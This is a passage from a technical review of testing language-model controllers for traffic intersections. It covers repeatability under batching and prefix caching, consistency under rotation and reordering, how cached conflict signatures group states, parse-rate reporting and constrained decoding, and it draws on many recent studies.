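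An operator with its own server can more simply process one request at a time. Gond and colleagues dismiss this because it wastes most of the GPU's capacity, but the waste would hardly matter for LIDSA, which called its model only about 19 times an hour at medium traffic.

Even with greedy decoding and one request at a time, the same prompt may get different answers if the server reuses earlier work. Most servers store their intermediate results for the beginning of a prompt and use them again when another prompt begins the same way. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) tested this prefix reuse under those conditions. With reuse turned off, repeated runs matched in every token and every probability, in all ten configurations. With it on, the server sometimes gave different answers depending on whether it had stored results to reuse. For one Qwen model this happened in 37.4% of the test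 episodes, and in 82.5% when the model's weights had been compressed to four bits. Episodes averaged about ten requests, so the rate per answer was lower.

The variation again comes from the order of addition, which changes because a server that reuses stored results processes fewer tokens in one pass. Prefix reuse suits a controller whose prompts all begin with the same long instructions. Turning it off makes each call somewhat slower but removes the variation.

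LIDSA's store of past roles is also a crude remedy for inconsistent output, because a repeated conflict gets the same roles for as long as the entry lasts. But if the stored answer came from a near tie, the program keeps repeating a choice that was made largely by chance.

### How to test for it

A good test first shows that the equipment can produce identical answers, then changes one condition at a time. On the operator's own server, it could run as follows:

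1. Save the exact text of each prompt. Fix the model version, number format, software versions, type and number of GPUs, temperature, seed, reasoning setting and token limit.
2. Send each prompt repeatedly to an otherwise idle server, with prefix reuse off. Every probability should match to the last digit. If one doesn't, some cause is still uncontrolled.
3. Send the same prompts in batches of different sizes, with different neighbours each time.
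4. Turn prefix reuse on, and compare answers that used stored results with answers that didn't. Check the number of reused tokens that the server reports. *Same Request, Different Answer* describes a server command for erasing the stored results that reported success and left them in place.
5. For every call, record the probabilities of the role tokens, the raw text and the parsed decision, and report how often each of the three differed.

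The prompts should include near ties, such as two ordinary cars at equal distances. A model could give the same answer every time in easy cases, such as those with an ambulance, and still change its answer between runs on near ties.

A quick test tends to miss changes in load. Ten identical calls in a row, like those in LIDSA's determinism scenario, may all be processed in batches of similar size and give the same output for that reason. Ten calls is also a small sample, which would have missed the split between Queens and New York City about 92% of the time.

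The test has to be repeated after software updates. *God Does Not Play Dice* (Bao, Wang and Chen, 2026) examined GPU kernels that AI agents had written and published. Of the 83 kernels to which batch invariance applied, 19 lacked it. Developers usually check such kernels for correct results and speed, and a kernel can pass both checks even if the last digits of its output depend on the batch.

A customer of a hosted service can fix only the prompt and the settings the provider exposes, and can't control the batch, the hardware, the number format or the stored results. Hydari and Iqbal point out that a seed usually can't remove the effects of these factors. The best substitute for controlling the load is to spread the calls over busy and quiet hours for several days, which shows how much the answers vary but not why.

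Cloud providers may also put a new version of a model behind the same name without telling anyone (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, *Stochastic CHAOS*, 2026). OpenAI has offered a "system fingerprint" with its answers to help callers notice changes, but promises only that results will be mostly consistent. An operator can ask for a dated version where one exists, log any fingerprint, and send a fixed set of test states every day. If the fingerprint or the decisions change, the earlier test results no longer apply. For a safety-critical system, this is a strong reason to run an open-weight model on the operator's own hardware, even if the best hosted model is more capable.

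### The dispute over determinism

Gond and colleagues want determinism for safety audits, regression tests and debugging. Suppose an engineer is investigating a near miss at the intersection. The engineer can look up the cars' original roles in a log, but will also want to change one detail, such as the ambulance's distance, and see whether the roles change. If the answers vary even when the input is the same, a new role may have nothing to do with the distance. The engineer has the same problem when checking whether a correction to the prompt worked.

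Joshi and colleagues argue against making determinism the norm. In their view, a language model computes a distribution of answers, and a single fixed answer hides both the model's uncertainty and the rare but dangerous answers that sampling would sometimes produce. Their evidence includes tests with prompts designed to extract harmful answers. With greedy decoding, DeepSeek-R1-Distill gave a harmful answer to 3% of the prompts. When they sampled eight answers to each prompt, at least one was harmful for 28% of the prompts.

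Part of this gap comes from having eight tries instead of one. If each draw has a probability q of being bad, the chance of at least one bad answer in k draws is

1 − (1 − q)^k

If each draw had a 2% chance of giving a bad answer, LIDSA's 19 calls in an hour would have a 32% chance of giving at least one. Greedy decoding doesn't draw at random, so the 28% figure would overstate the risk at an intersection that uses it. The 3% figure could still understate the risk, because a rounding difference or a small change in the prompt can make the model choose a bad answer that had ranked just below the chosen one.

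Much of the disagreement is about what "determinism" means. Joshi and colleagues count greedy decoding as part of strict determinism, and their experiments compare greedy decoding with sampling. The remedies described above don't require greedy decoding. Zhao and colleagues tested CoRun at a temperature of 0.6 with a fixed seed, and each of their 32 prompts got the same answer alone as in a batch of 32. An engineer can therefore draw ten answers with ten recorded seeds, see how much they differ, and replay any of them later. Joshi and colleagues accept deterministic modes for debugging and regression tests. For a safety-critical system, it makes sense both to make the computation repeatable and to check how much the answers vary.

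Determinism and replay are not enough if a model gives the same wrong answer every time. If a model wrongly makes an ambulance yield in ten greedy runs out of ten, its determinism is perfect and a replay reproduces the mistake exactly. The replay helps engineers find the cause and confirm a fix, but only after someone has noticed that the answer is wrong.

Whether repeated sampling would have given a warning depends on the probabilities the model assigned to each answer. If YIELD had 0.51 and CLEAR 0.48, about half of ten sampled answers would have let the ambulance through, and the split would have indicated a problem. If YIELD had 0.999, only about one in a thousand samples would have differed. A model can be wrong even when its samples almost all agree, and to catch such an error the tester has to compare the answer with the correct one, which in this case can be found from LIDSA's written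 precedence rules.

Determinism makes errors easier to find in testing. A model that wrongly makes an ambulance yield in 1% of runs will pass a ten-run test about nine times out of ten and fail later on the road. If a deterministic model makes this error in a given state, it will fail the first test that includes that state. If no test includes it, the model will repeat the mistake at every junction where it runs whenever that state occurs. A pass also covers only the exact input tested, because a deterministic model can still treat an ambulance at 150 metres correctly and one at 149 metres wrongly.

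## Whether equivalent states get the same answer

Repeating a prompt tests only one state. To find out whether a model treats an ambulance at 149 metres like one at 150, a tester has to compare its answers across equivalent states, which differ only in ways that should leave the decision unchanged or change only its labels.

### Deciding which states are equivalent

The simplest definition is a list of permitted changes. Two states are equivalent if changes on the list turn one into the other. For an intersection that follows LIDSA's precedence rules, the list might have four entries:

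- The prompt lists the approaches in a different order.
- A vehicle gets a different identifier.
- All the traffic moves a quarter turn around the junction, so that whatever was in the north is now in the east.
- A number changes by an amount that makes no difference under the rules. The ambulance may be at 149 metres instead of 150, because the precedence order never mentions distance.

These entries hold only under certain conditions. Adding half a second to a car's 12.0-second wait changes who goes first if a similar car has waited 12.4 seconds, but not if that car has waited 40. A quarter turn preserves the correct answer only if the four approaches are alike, as they are in LIDSA's simulated junction, where each is a single lane 600 metres long. A mirror image is more likely than a rotation to change the correct answer because it swaps left and right turns, and where traffic keeps to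 the right, only cars turning left cut across oncoming traffic.

Even reordering the inputs can change what a question means. In *Same Evidence, Different Answer*, Paruchuri, Koyejo and Adeli (2026) tested whether models change their answers when the same images appear in a different order. They had to drop 52 of the 70 questions in one set because the wording referred to an image by its position. A prompt that breaks ties in favour of the approach listed first would cause the same problem. At the intersection, a short program that applies the written rules can check the list of permitted changes. If a change alters the program's answer in a way it shouldn't, that change doesn't belong on the list.

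### Answers that should turn with the traffic

Write s for a state, g for a permitted change, g·s for the changed state and f(s) for the decision. Invariance means that the answer stays the same:

f(g·s) = f(s)

Equivariance means that the answer is relabelled in the same way as the input:

f(g·s) = g·f(s)

LIDSA's answers should not change when the prompt lists the approaches in a different order or gives a vehicle a new identifier, because roles belong to approaches. If the approaches are rotated, the roles should rotate with them. The table shows the earlier example, which had the ambulance in the north, after a quarter turn clockwise.

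| Approach | Original traffic | Role | Rotated traffic | Expected role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | Ambulance | CLEAR | Empty | None |
| East | Car | YIELD | Ambulance | CLEAR |
| South | Car | CLEAR | Car that was in the east | YIELD |
| West | Empty | None | Car that was in the south | CLEAR |

After the state is rotated by a quarter turn, a model that repeated its original answer word for word would make the ambulance yield. To score the test, the tester rotates each new answer back by a quarter turn and compares it with the original, just as they would compare two answers to the same prompt.

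Software testers call such a requirement a metamorphic relation, and they can check it without knowing the right answer. If the positions of two cars are rotated, for example, the same car should still go first, even if nobody can say which one that should be. *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025) applies the idea to self-driving software. Some of its relations require the output to stay the same, such as a car's steering around an obstacle when the obstacle's speed changes. Others require it to change, such as a lower speed at night.

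### Ties that symmetry cannot break

Suppose four identical cars arrive together, one from each direction, all going straight on, with equal distances, priorities and waits. A quarter turn leaves this state exactly as it was, so g·s = s. For an equivariant rule, it follows that

f(s) = f(g·s) = g·f(s)

The answer must therefore also be unchanged by a quarter turn, which is possible only if all four approaches get the same role. If all get CLEAR, the cars meet in the middle, and if all get YIELD, no car moves. SHARE is for jammed approaches, and here it would send four cars into the box together. The two sensible answers are to let north and south go first or to let east and west go first, but an equivariant rule can't choose between them because a quarter turn changes each into the other.

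When two evenly matched cars arrive from the north and the east, no rotation leaves the state unchanged, so an equivariant rule can choose which goes first. Under the rule of giving way to traffic from the right, for example, the driver from the east waits for the northern car. With four cars, one from each direction, every driver has a car on the right, so the rule leads to deadlock.

Adding a tie-breaker to the state solves this problem. Ordinary software can pick an approach at random and add it to the prompt as a field, or it can record which approach currently has right of way. The four cars are then no longer interchangeable, and rotating the traffic a quarter turn rotates the tie-breaker with it. Recording the random pick also keeps the decision repeatable, which it wouldn't be if the model chose by sampling.

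A model that gets no tie-breaker but still gives a workable answer must be relying on something else, such as the word "north" or the order of the list. This would be easy to miss in testing and could delay drivers from the west at every tie. A fair test of equivariance should leave out perfectly symmetric states, since no workable answer to them is equivariant.

### How LIDSA groups states

LIDSA in effect treats states as equivalent if they share what Lakas and colleagues call a conflict signature. The program reduces each state to its signature and calls the model only if its table of stored roles has no entry for that signature.

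For each approach, the signature contains the approach's name, its dominant priority class and a set of bands for urgency, waiting time, queue pressure, queue length and energy preference. A band is a range of values that the program treats as one. For a wait of w seconds, the band number is

min(⌊w / 5⌋, 24)

where the brackets mean rounding down. Waits of 11 and 14 seconds both fall into band 2, and every wait of two minutes or more falls into band 24.

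These bands don't quite match the written rules. Suppose two ordinary cars have waited 11 seconds in the north and 14 in the east. Under the rules, the eastern car goes first. If the waits are swapped, the northern car should go first, but the signature is the same as long as the other bands match, so both states get whichever roles the program stored first. The wrong order hardly matters when the waits differ by three seconds, but above the cap the program treats a wait of two minutes the same as one of ten.

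A more serious gap is that the published signature has no field for the manoeuvre, although whether two approaches conflict depends on where the leading vehicles are going. Two cars that face each other can both have CLEAR if both go straight on, but they conflict if one turns left. Unless an undefined field marked "net" carries this information, the two states share a signature. If one car turns left, the program would then send both into the junction with roles meant for going straight on, and only the watchdog would keep them apart.

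Lakas and colleagues end the signature with the approach that currently has right of way, to separate mirror-image states. The symmetry argument calls for this kind of tie-breaker, but they describe it as part of the signature and don't mention it in their summary of what the model receives. If the prompt omits it, the table keeps separate entries for the two states even though the model receives the same tie in both.

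Because the signature includes the name of each approach, the program stores the four rotations of a conflict separately, and the model could get one right and another wrong. A simple fix would be to rotate every state to a standard position before the lookup, for example with the highest-priority vehicle in the north, and rotate the roles back afterwards. All four rotations would then get matching answers, and the program would need fewer calls. It would still need a rule for breaking ties for the standard position.

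### What the cache guarantees

A signature keeps its first answer for the whole run because Lakas and colleagues leave expiry rules to future work. Each run starts with an empty table, so a tie that went to the north in one run may go to the east in the next.

A mistake in the first answer is just as permanent. Suppose again that each call has a 2% chance of giving a bad set of roles. At medium traffic, LIDSA made about 1,600 role decisions in an hour, so without a cache about 32 of them would be bad. With the cache, the average is still 32 if all entries are used equally often, but the errors fall in fewer hours. With 19 calls, about two hours in three would have no bad decisions and the rest would average about 100, so a short trial would probably not include any.

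However, a table of 19 entries is short enough to check. Engineers could fill it in advance, compare each entry with the written rules and correct the bad ones. The work grows with traffic. At high demand, the program stored about 118 entries in an hour and reused each one only about seven times.

### Measuring agreement

After turning the rotated answers back, the tester can score equivalent states the same way as repeats. The several common measures can disagree sharply.

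The share matching the most common answer is the easiest to read. *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* (2026) computes it over the 24 possible orders of four answer options. All-runs agreement is stricter, and counts a state only if every answer matches. The pairwise flip rate is the share of pairs of answers that differ. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, use a fourth measure, outcome consistency. If a model succeeds on task t in a share p_t of its runs, its score over T tasks is

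C = (1/T) Σ_t (2p_t − 1)²

The score for a task is 1 if the model always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. The table shows all four measures for five invented ambulance states, each sent ten times.

| Ten answers | Share matching the most common | All agree | Pairs that differ | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 correct | 100% | Yes | 0% | 1.00 |
| 9 correct, 1 makes the ambulance yield | 90% | No | 20% | 0.64 |
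| 5 correct, 5 make the ambulance yield | 50% | No | 56% | 0.00 |
| 10 make the ambulance yield | 100% | Yes | 0% | 1.00 |
| 5 make the ambulance yield, 5 give both sides CLEAR | 50% | No | 56% | 1.00 |
| Average | 78% | 40% of states | 26% | 0.73 |

Only 48% of these answers are correct, which can't be seen from any of the averages. Outcome consistency also has a weakness for this purpose. In the last state, the model alternates between two dangerous answers but gets a perfect score because both count as failures. For a structured decision, it is better to compare the decisions themselves.

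A test with few runs can also miss inconsistency. If an answer changes one time in twenty, ten runs will all agree about 60% of the time, but fifty runs will all agree only about 8% of the time. Using few runs also inflates outcome consistency. With the five runs that Rabanser and colleagues used, a model that succeeds or fails at random scores 0.2 on average instead of 0.

### Measurements of repeated decisions

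The closest match to a safety-critical structured decision comes from *A Retrieval-Augmented Language Assistant for Unmanned Aircraft Safety Assessment and Regulatory Compliance*, in which Immordino, Vaiuso and Righi (2026) built an assistant for assessing drone flights. The assistant gives an open-weight OpenAI model a few facts about a planned flight, such as the type of airspace, along with passages from European regulations. The model returns one category at a time in JSON. The researchers sent each request ten times at a temperature of 0.2 and compared the majority answer with labels they had assigned by hand.

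| Category | Agreement between runs | Accuracy of the majority answer |
|---|---|---|
| Likely regulatory pathway | 83.3% | 66.6% |
| Initial ground risk | 86.7% | 80.3% |
| Initial air risk | 96.7% | 80.3% |
| Expected depth of assessment | 100% | 100% |
| Overall | 91.7% | 81.8% |

The least stable category was also the least accurate, so disagreement gave some warning of error. But the air risk answers were almost perfectly stable and still wrong about a fifth of the time. These figures need some caution. Immordino and colleagues report five flights with ten runs each, which would make every agreement figure a multiple of 2%, but the printed values fit three flights.

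Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models five times on each task of two benchmarks, one for general assistants and one for customer service. They set the temperature to zero where the model allowed it. Outcome consistency was low for all models, and smaller models often matched or beat larger ones. They suggest that a larger model has more ways to approach a task and so varies more between runs.

A different problem appears when a model sees its own earlier decision. Lee and Park (2026), in *Measuring and Improving Behavioral Consistency in Large Language Models*, gave 26 models Korean-language decision problems about student life. In some trials they fed a model's previous answer back to it as context. The newer models had a decision-flip rate of 38.5%. This fell to 6.9% when the prompt made them sort the information into facts, assumptions and emotional signals before deciding. Lee and Park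 do not claim that the decisions improved.

The tie-breaker field tells the model which approach has right of way, and so also feeds an earlier decision back to it. The field should only settle ties. A tester can check this by taking a state with an ambulance, changing only which approach is recorded as having right of way, and confirming that the roles stay the same.

### What happens when the order changes

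Models are often sensitive to order even when order carries no meaning. In *On the Brittleness of LLMs* (2025), Llama 3.3 70B correctly answered whether the set "Hearts, Clubs, Spades" contained the text "East", but answered wrongly when Clubs and Spades were swapped. Errors like this affected only a few percent of the questions.

Paruchuri and colleagues found more instability in harder tasks. They gave 18 models the same material in six different orders and counted a flip if any answer differed. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, flipping on 13.4% of trials. One test shuffled short passages of evidence, which is the closest match to listing the approaches in a different order. In that test, Gemini flipped on 13% of questions, ChatGPT 5.5 on 23% and Claude Opus 4.7 on 24%. More capable models flipped less, so models released since the tests ran in May 2026 may do better.

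Some of these flips would have happened without reordering, for the numerical reasons that make answers to identical prompts vary. Paruchuri and colleagues therefore sent the original order six times to two Gemini models and subtracted that flip rate. A substantial effect of order remained. *Do System One Decisions Add Up?* (2026) includes a similar comparison for Jev, TypeSafe's typed decision service. On three sets of questions, reordering the options moved 6% to 17% of the probability between options, while repeating an identical request moved about 2% to 4%. Reordering changed the chosen option in 5.8% to 20% of comparisons for Jev and 62% to 77% for Laya, another decision model.

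The number of options strongly affects how consistently a model answers when they are reordered. *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models* (Liu, Go and colleagues, 2026) measured the worst-case accuracy of ten decision models, meaning the share of questions that a model gets right under every order tested. The worst-case accuracy of OpenAI's Decisions API was 97.8% of its average accuracy with four options, but only 44.2% with 151. Part of that drop comes from the test itself, which used as many orders as there were options and so gave the model more chances to fail when there were more options.

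This affects how to phrase the question to a typed service at the intersection. Asking for the role of one approach at a time gives three options, but the service could then give CLEAR to two conflicting approaches. Asking for a complete set of roles avoids that problem but gives 3⁴ = 81 options when all four approaches are occupied.

Rabanser and colleagues report more reassuring results. Most models did about as well as before when the format of the data changed, for instance when JSON fields were reordered or parameters renamed. Rewording the instructions did more harm, though how much varied between models. However, their score is accuracy after the change divided by accuracy before it, so a model that loses ten tasks and gains ten others gets a perfect score even though twenty results have changed. A good score is therefore compatible with the flips that Paruchuri and colleagues counted.

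### Reducing the effect of order

The easiest precaution is to have the software always list the approaches in the same order. This stops reordering from changing the answer, but the model may still favour whichever approach comes first. The effect of order may also be larger when the model has to consider several vehicles. *Does Every Instance Count Equally?* (2026) tested prompts containing several items and found that models generally did best when the items with the most common label came first. When those items were in the middle, accuracy was often lower than random guessing would achieve.

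A more thorough method is to ask the same question in several orders and combine the answers. In tests on a small model that Liu and colleagues trained, worst-case accuracy was on average 10.4 percentage points below average accuracy. Combining the answers from eight random orders reduced the gap to 3.5 points but took eight times the computation. Correcting for a general preference for certain positions didn't help, which suggests that the effect depends on the question, so a tester can't measure the bias once and subtract it everywhere.

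Liu and colleagues got the best results by changing the model. An ordinary model processes each option in the context of the options before it. With tree attention, the model processes each option separately, as a branch from the same question, and gives every branch the same starting position, so the order of the options can't affect the result. A model trained this way had the same average accuracy as the ordinary one, 67.9%, and its worst-case accuracy was no lower than its average. Adding tree attention to the ordinary model without retraining lowered accuracy by 1.1 points. The method only covers the list of options, so the order of the vehicles in the state could still affect the answer.

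Four approaches can be listed in 24 orders, but the tester needs only four of those orders to put each approach in each position once. Combining these with the four rotations gives 16 versions of a state. Varying order and rotation separately shows whether a model favours the first entry or the word "north". Sending the original version another 16 times shows how much the answers vary when the input stays the same.

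### Different states should get different answers

A model that assigns YIELD to every approach would pass all these tests, yet no car would ever cross. Its output is deterministic, unaffected by reordering, and correct under rotation because all four approaches get the same answer. Consistency tests therefore need to be paired with tests that change the state in a way that should change the decision.

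Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman (2026), in *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model*, built such a test for industrial controllers. In one example, an operator types "Set machine speed to 100 RPM". The model should allow the command if the light curtain, a safety sensor that detects anything crossing its beams, is clear, and deny it if something is blocking the curtain. The test has 15 such pairs, each with one command and two machine states that require opposite answers. The model passes a pair only if it allows the command in the safe state and denies it in the unsafe one.

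Four open-weight models first received the command alone, then also the safety rules, then also the machine's current state. The two prompts in a pair are identical until the state is added, so a deterministic model gives both the same answer and must get exactly one wrong. Guessing doesn't improve the expected score, because a model that answers "allow" with probability q is right with probability q in one state and 1 − q in the other, which averages one correct answer per pair.

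| Model | Pairs correct: command only | With rules | With rules and state | Cases where all five repeats agreed, with rules and state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 0 of 15 | 0 | 13 | 45 of 50 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 1 | 1 | 11 | 49 of 50 |
| Mistral 7B | 0 | 0 | 4 | 49 of 50 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 44 of 50 |

The few successes without the state came from random variation between calls. With the state, agreement between repeats barely indicated whether a model could distinguish the cases. Mistral 7B was as repeatable as Qwen but solved about a third as many pairs. Llama gave the same answer across repeats in 44 of 50 cases but solved no pairs, because it denied nearly everything.

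Mistral 7B was making some use of the state, although it solved four pairs and tossing a fair coin would solve about as many (a quarter of the pairs, or 3.75 on average). Coin tosses would also get about that many pairs exactly backwards, and Mistral 7B got none backwards. When Taukoor and colleagues exchanged the two states in each pair, its answers again reversed correctly in four pairs.

Ordinary accuracy would have been misleading here. Given only the command, Mistral Small denied every case and scored 66%, while Mistral 7B allowed every case and scored 34%, because 33 of the 50 cases called for a denial. If most cases had called for allowing the command, the ranking would have been reversed. The test is small and these four models are far weaker than the best current ones, so the scores are weak evidence of how a newer model would do. However, a missing fact limits what any model can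 do, including a newer one.

The same check applies to LIDSA's prompt, which has one entry for the leading vehicle on each approach. Suppose an ambulance is third in the northern queue. The emergency rule covers any approach that contains an emergency vehicle, so the northern approach should get CLEAR. If the entry gives only the leading vehicle's priority class, the prompt is the same with and without the ambulance, and no model could get both cases right. Giving the highest priority class in the queue would fix this.

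The two states in a good test pair for the intersection differ in only one fact. For example, an ordinary car in the north becomes an ambulance, or the car facing it turns left instead of going straight. The tester should run each pair through the model alone and through the whole system, with the cache on and one state sent right after the other. A model may answer correctly for both states in the left-turn pair, but if they share a signature, the program will never send the second one to the model.

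## Whether a program can read and act on the output

Consistency tests compare decisions, so they require a program to extract a decision from every answer. Sometimes it can't, even when the model is nearly always right. In *When Correct Isn't Usable*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o school maths problems and a short prompt asking for JSON. The model solved 95.7% of the problems, but a strict parser could not read any of the answers because GPT-4o had wrapped the JSON in code fences, markers that make text appear as code in a chat window.

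### Five checks on one answer

In the earlier example, the correct answer gives CLEAR to the ambulance in the north and the car in the south, and YIELD to the car in the east. Software can run five checks on the model's answer. Each answer in the table fails the check in its row but passes the checks above it.

| Check | Answer that fails | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The text parses | `{"north": "CLEAR", "east": "YIELD", "south": "CLEAR",}` | JSON forbids a comma before the closing brace |
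| It fits the schema | `{"north": "CLEAR", "east": "YIELD"}` | The required field for the south is missing |
| The state allows each action | `{"north": "CLEAR", "east": "YIELD", "south": "SHARE"}` | SHARE is only for jammed approaches, and the south has no queue |
| The fields agree with one another | `{"north": "CLEAR", "east": "CLEAR", "south": "CLEAR"}` | The ambulance and the eastern car both have right of way on crossing paths |
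| The decision is correct | `{"north": "YIELD", "east": "CLEAR", "south": "YIELD"}` | Nobody collides, but the ambulance waits for a car |

The first two checks need only the answer and the schema. The next two also need the state, because queues determine whether SHARE makes sense and the vehicles' intended turns determine which approaches conflict. The last check needs the right answer, which LIDSA's written rules supply in most cases. A parse rate covers the first two checks at most, so an answer that gives all three vehicles CLEAR would count as a success.

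Valid JSON can still fail to fit the required schema. Microsoft's *Separating Deterministic Extraction from AI Inference in Industrial Summarization* (2026) describes a prototype that turned shift logs into JSON summaries. In tests on synthetic logs, every summary was valid JSON, but none had content in all the required sections. The engineers then went through the schema field by field. They used ordinary software to copy values the log already held, such as timestamps, and left only the judgements to the model. Software also wrote an explicit "nothing to report" entry in any section that would otherwise have been empty. After these changes, every summary fit the schema, though some of the improvement came from software filling empty sections rather than from better answers by the model.

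The same division of work could prevent the fourth failure at the intersection. The software already has the pairs of approaches that conflict, so it could have the model choose which of each pair goes first and then assign the roles itself. Two conflicting vehicles would then never both get CLEAR, whichever the model chose.

### Counting every call

The first-pass parse rate is the share of all calls whose first output a program can read without repair, retry or fallback. Reading includes the schema check, since a program can't use a role the schema doesn't define. A retry counts as part of the original call.

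The choice of denominator can greatly change the result. Suppose a log covers 1,000 calls. On the first attempt, 900 return readable answers, 40 return malformed answers, 30 are cut off at the token limit, 10 return refusals and 20 time out. The software retries each of the 100 failures once; 70 retries return readable answers and 30 time out.

| What the report counts | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
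| First attempts, all calls | 900 / 1,000 | 90.0% |
| First attempts, without timeouts | 900 / 980 | 91.8% |
| First attempts, without timeouts or refusals | 900 / 970 | 92.8% |
| First attempts, without timeouts, refusals or truncated answers | 900 / 940 | 95.7% |
| Final result after retries, all calls | 970 / 1,000 | 97.0% |
| Final result after retries, without timeouts | 970 / 970 | 100% |

An operator could truthfully publish any of these figures, but only the top one is the first-pass parse rate. The difference matters on the road because the cars keep moving during a retry. Repairing the output can also change the parse rate. A parser that strips code fences, for example, would have read GPT-4o's maths answers. A tester should therefore publish the strict rate and can put the repaired rate beside it.

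*Late but Valuable* (Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez, 2026), a study of model decisions in simulated laboratories, follows the stricter practice of keeping failed, refused, truncated and malformed responses in the total. It scores each one as the preset action that would have replaced it.

Measured accuracy can depend heavily on whether invalid outputs are counted. *ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on filling in JSON schemas from 35 PDF documents. The models got 72.9% of the fields right in valid outputs, but only 4.6% across all outputs. Much of this gap comes from company filings, whose schema has 369 fields. The filings account for 84% of all the fields, and no model produced valid output for any filing. Without them, accuracy across all outputs is 28.0%. The valid outputs came mostly from the easier documents, so 72.9% isn't a forecast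 of what the models would score with the format problems solved.

### How constrained decoding works

Constrained decoding prevents format errors while the model is writing. At each step, it blocks every token that would break the required format. Suppose the schema has a single field for the eastern approach, so that a valid answer looks like `{"east": "YIELD"}`. The procedure has five steps:

1. Before the first call, the software compiles the schema into a grammar, which records what may come next at every point in a valid answer. At the start, only an opening brace may come next. After `"east":`, only one of the three roles may.
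2. The model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, as usual. A vocabulary is large: Li, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification*, give 128,000 tokens for Llama 3 and 262,000 for Gemma 3.
3. The software masks the forbidden tokens by setting their probabilities to zero.
4. It renormalises the rest, dividing each by their sum so that they again add up to 1.
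5. It chooses a token, by greedy decoding or by sampling, and returns to step 2 until the object is complete.

If Z is the total probability of the allowed tokens, an allowed token with probability p ends up with

p_C = p / Z

At the first step, the model might give 0.6 to "Sure", 0.3 to a code fence and 0.1 to an opening brace. The mask allows only the brace, so its probability becomes 1. Suppose that at the role field, the model gives the highest probability to WAIT, which isn't in the schema. If each role is a single token, Z, the total probability of the allowed roles before masking, is 0.55.

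| Token | Before masking | After masking |
|---|---|---|
| WAIT | 0.45 | 0 |
| CLEAR | 0.30 | 0.545 |
| YIELD | 0.20 | 0.364 |
| SHARE | 0.05 | 0.091 |

Without the mask, greedy decoding writes WAIT, which has the right meaning but fails the schema. The mask changes the output to CLEAR, which the program can read but which sends the car across the ambulance's path. A prompt that listed the three permitted roles would probably have moved most of WAIT's probability to YIELD, which is a good reason to describe the format in the prompt even when the software enforces it.

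The computing time depends heavily on the software. The simplest method runs a parser on every token in the vocabulary at every step. Li and colleagues avoid this by working out in advance which tokens each parser state allows, and for JSON they compute masks up to 30 times faster than earlier methods. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (Chavan, 2026) reports times for two widely used tools. XGrammar compiled a schema in 4 to 8 milliseconds and slowed text generation by less than 4%. Outlines took between 2.0 and 4.9 seconds on average, depending on the model, and 19.5 seconds at worst. With Outlines, building a new schema for each state could use up the whole 5 seconds that LIDSA allows for an answer. The program can avoid this delay by compiling every schema at startup, because four approaches can be occupied in only 15 combinations.

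Galeone and colleagues measured a much larger slowdown on their servers, where constrained answers took 3.6 to 8.2 times as long as answers to a bare question. An operator therefore has to time its own combination of model, server and schema.

### What constrained decoding does not prevent

If the software supports every feature of the schema, each completed answer will fit it. A token limit can still cut off the JSON partway, because the mask controls which token comes next but not how many tokens the answer needs. This is unlikely for a set of roles, which is short, unless the schema also has a field for free text.

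A provider can also return a refusal instead of the object. If the grammar does not allow a refusal, the model has to output a role even when it would otherwise have declined. Adding a fourth value, such as UNSURE, would give it another option, and the software could treat that value like a missing answer.

Unsupported schema features cause a more abrupt failure, because a provider can reject the whole schema. ExtractBench tested models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which all offer a structured mode that uses constrained decoding, a technique intended to guarantee valid output. It ran 210 extractions once with the schema in the prompt and once in these modes, and the number of valid outputs fell from 107 to 77. Most of the drop came from the résumé schema, which the providers rejected outright, so its valid outputs went from 26 to none. On the other documents, the count fell from 81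 to 77.

Although those totals are similar, some individual results changed greatly. On research papers, structured mode raised GPT-5.2's share of correct fields from 6.2% to 51.0% and lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 49.0% to zero. The models date from late 2025, and providers have probably extended their support since. The documents were also far more demanding than a traffic decision. The smallest schema had 12 fields, with long lists inside them, while a set of roles has four fields and three permitted words. For an intersection, these results are a reason to confirm that the provider accepts the exact schema, and to check again after the provider changes its service.

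*The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) measured how often the values inside valid JSON are right. The 21 models tested were given a text, a question and a schema. The texts were encyclopedia passages, scanned documents that software had converted to text, and meeting transcripts.

| Source of the text | Records | Highest share of correct values | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
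| Encyclopedia passages | 5,000 | 83.0% | GLM-4.7 |
| Scanned documents | 209 | 67.2% | Gemma 4 31B |
| Meeting transcripts | 115 | 23.7% | Gemini 2.5 Flash |

On the encyclopedia passages, GPT-5.4's output fit the schema 99.9% of the time, but only 48.6% of its answers had every value right. The scoring is so strict that "United States" is marked wrong if the reference answer is "American". This understates how well the models summarise documents, but the same strictness is appropriate for roles, where no synonym is acceptable. Singh and colleagues have an interest in the ranking because it includes their company's model, which came sixth overall.

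They also tested schema enforcement on the meeting transcripts with three models. Enforcement mostly changed whether a program could read the answer and had little effect on whether the answer was right. For the two Gemini models, the share of outputs that fit the schema rose by almost 10 percentage points and the share of correct values rose by 2 to 3. For GPT-5.4, the share of outputs that fit the schema fell from 86.9% to 80.8%, and the share of correct values fell from 18.0% to 17.3%.

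### Whether constraints worsen decisions

In 2024, Tam and colleagues reported that language models reason worse inside a JSON schema than when they can write freely. The company dottxt, which develops constrained-decoding software, replied that the comparison was unfair. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) reviewed the dispute in *Constrained Decoding* and largely agreed with dottxt. They attribute most of the loss to differences in prompts and output formats, and they offer a proof that masking alone does no harm.

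The proof holds the prompt and any earlier reasoning fixed. Let Y* be the correct answer in the required format, let P(Y*) be its probability without constraints, and let Z_t be the total probability of the allowed tokens at step t of that answer. After masking and renormalising at each of its T steps, the answer's probability is

P_C(Y*) = P(Y*) / (Z_1 × Z_2 × … × Z_T)

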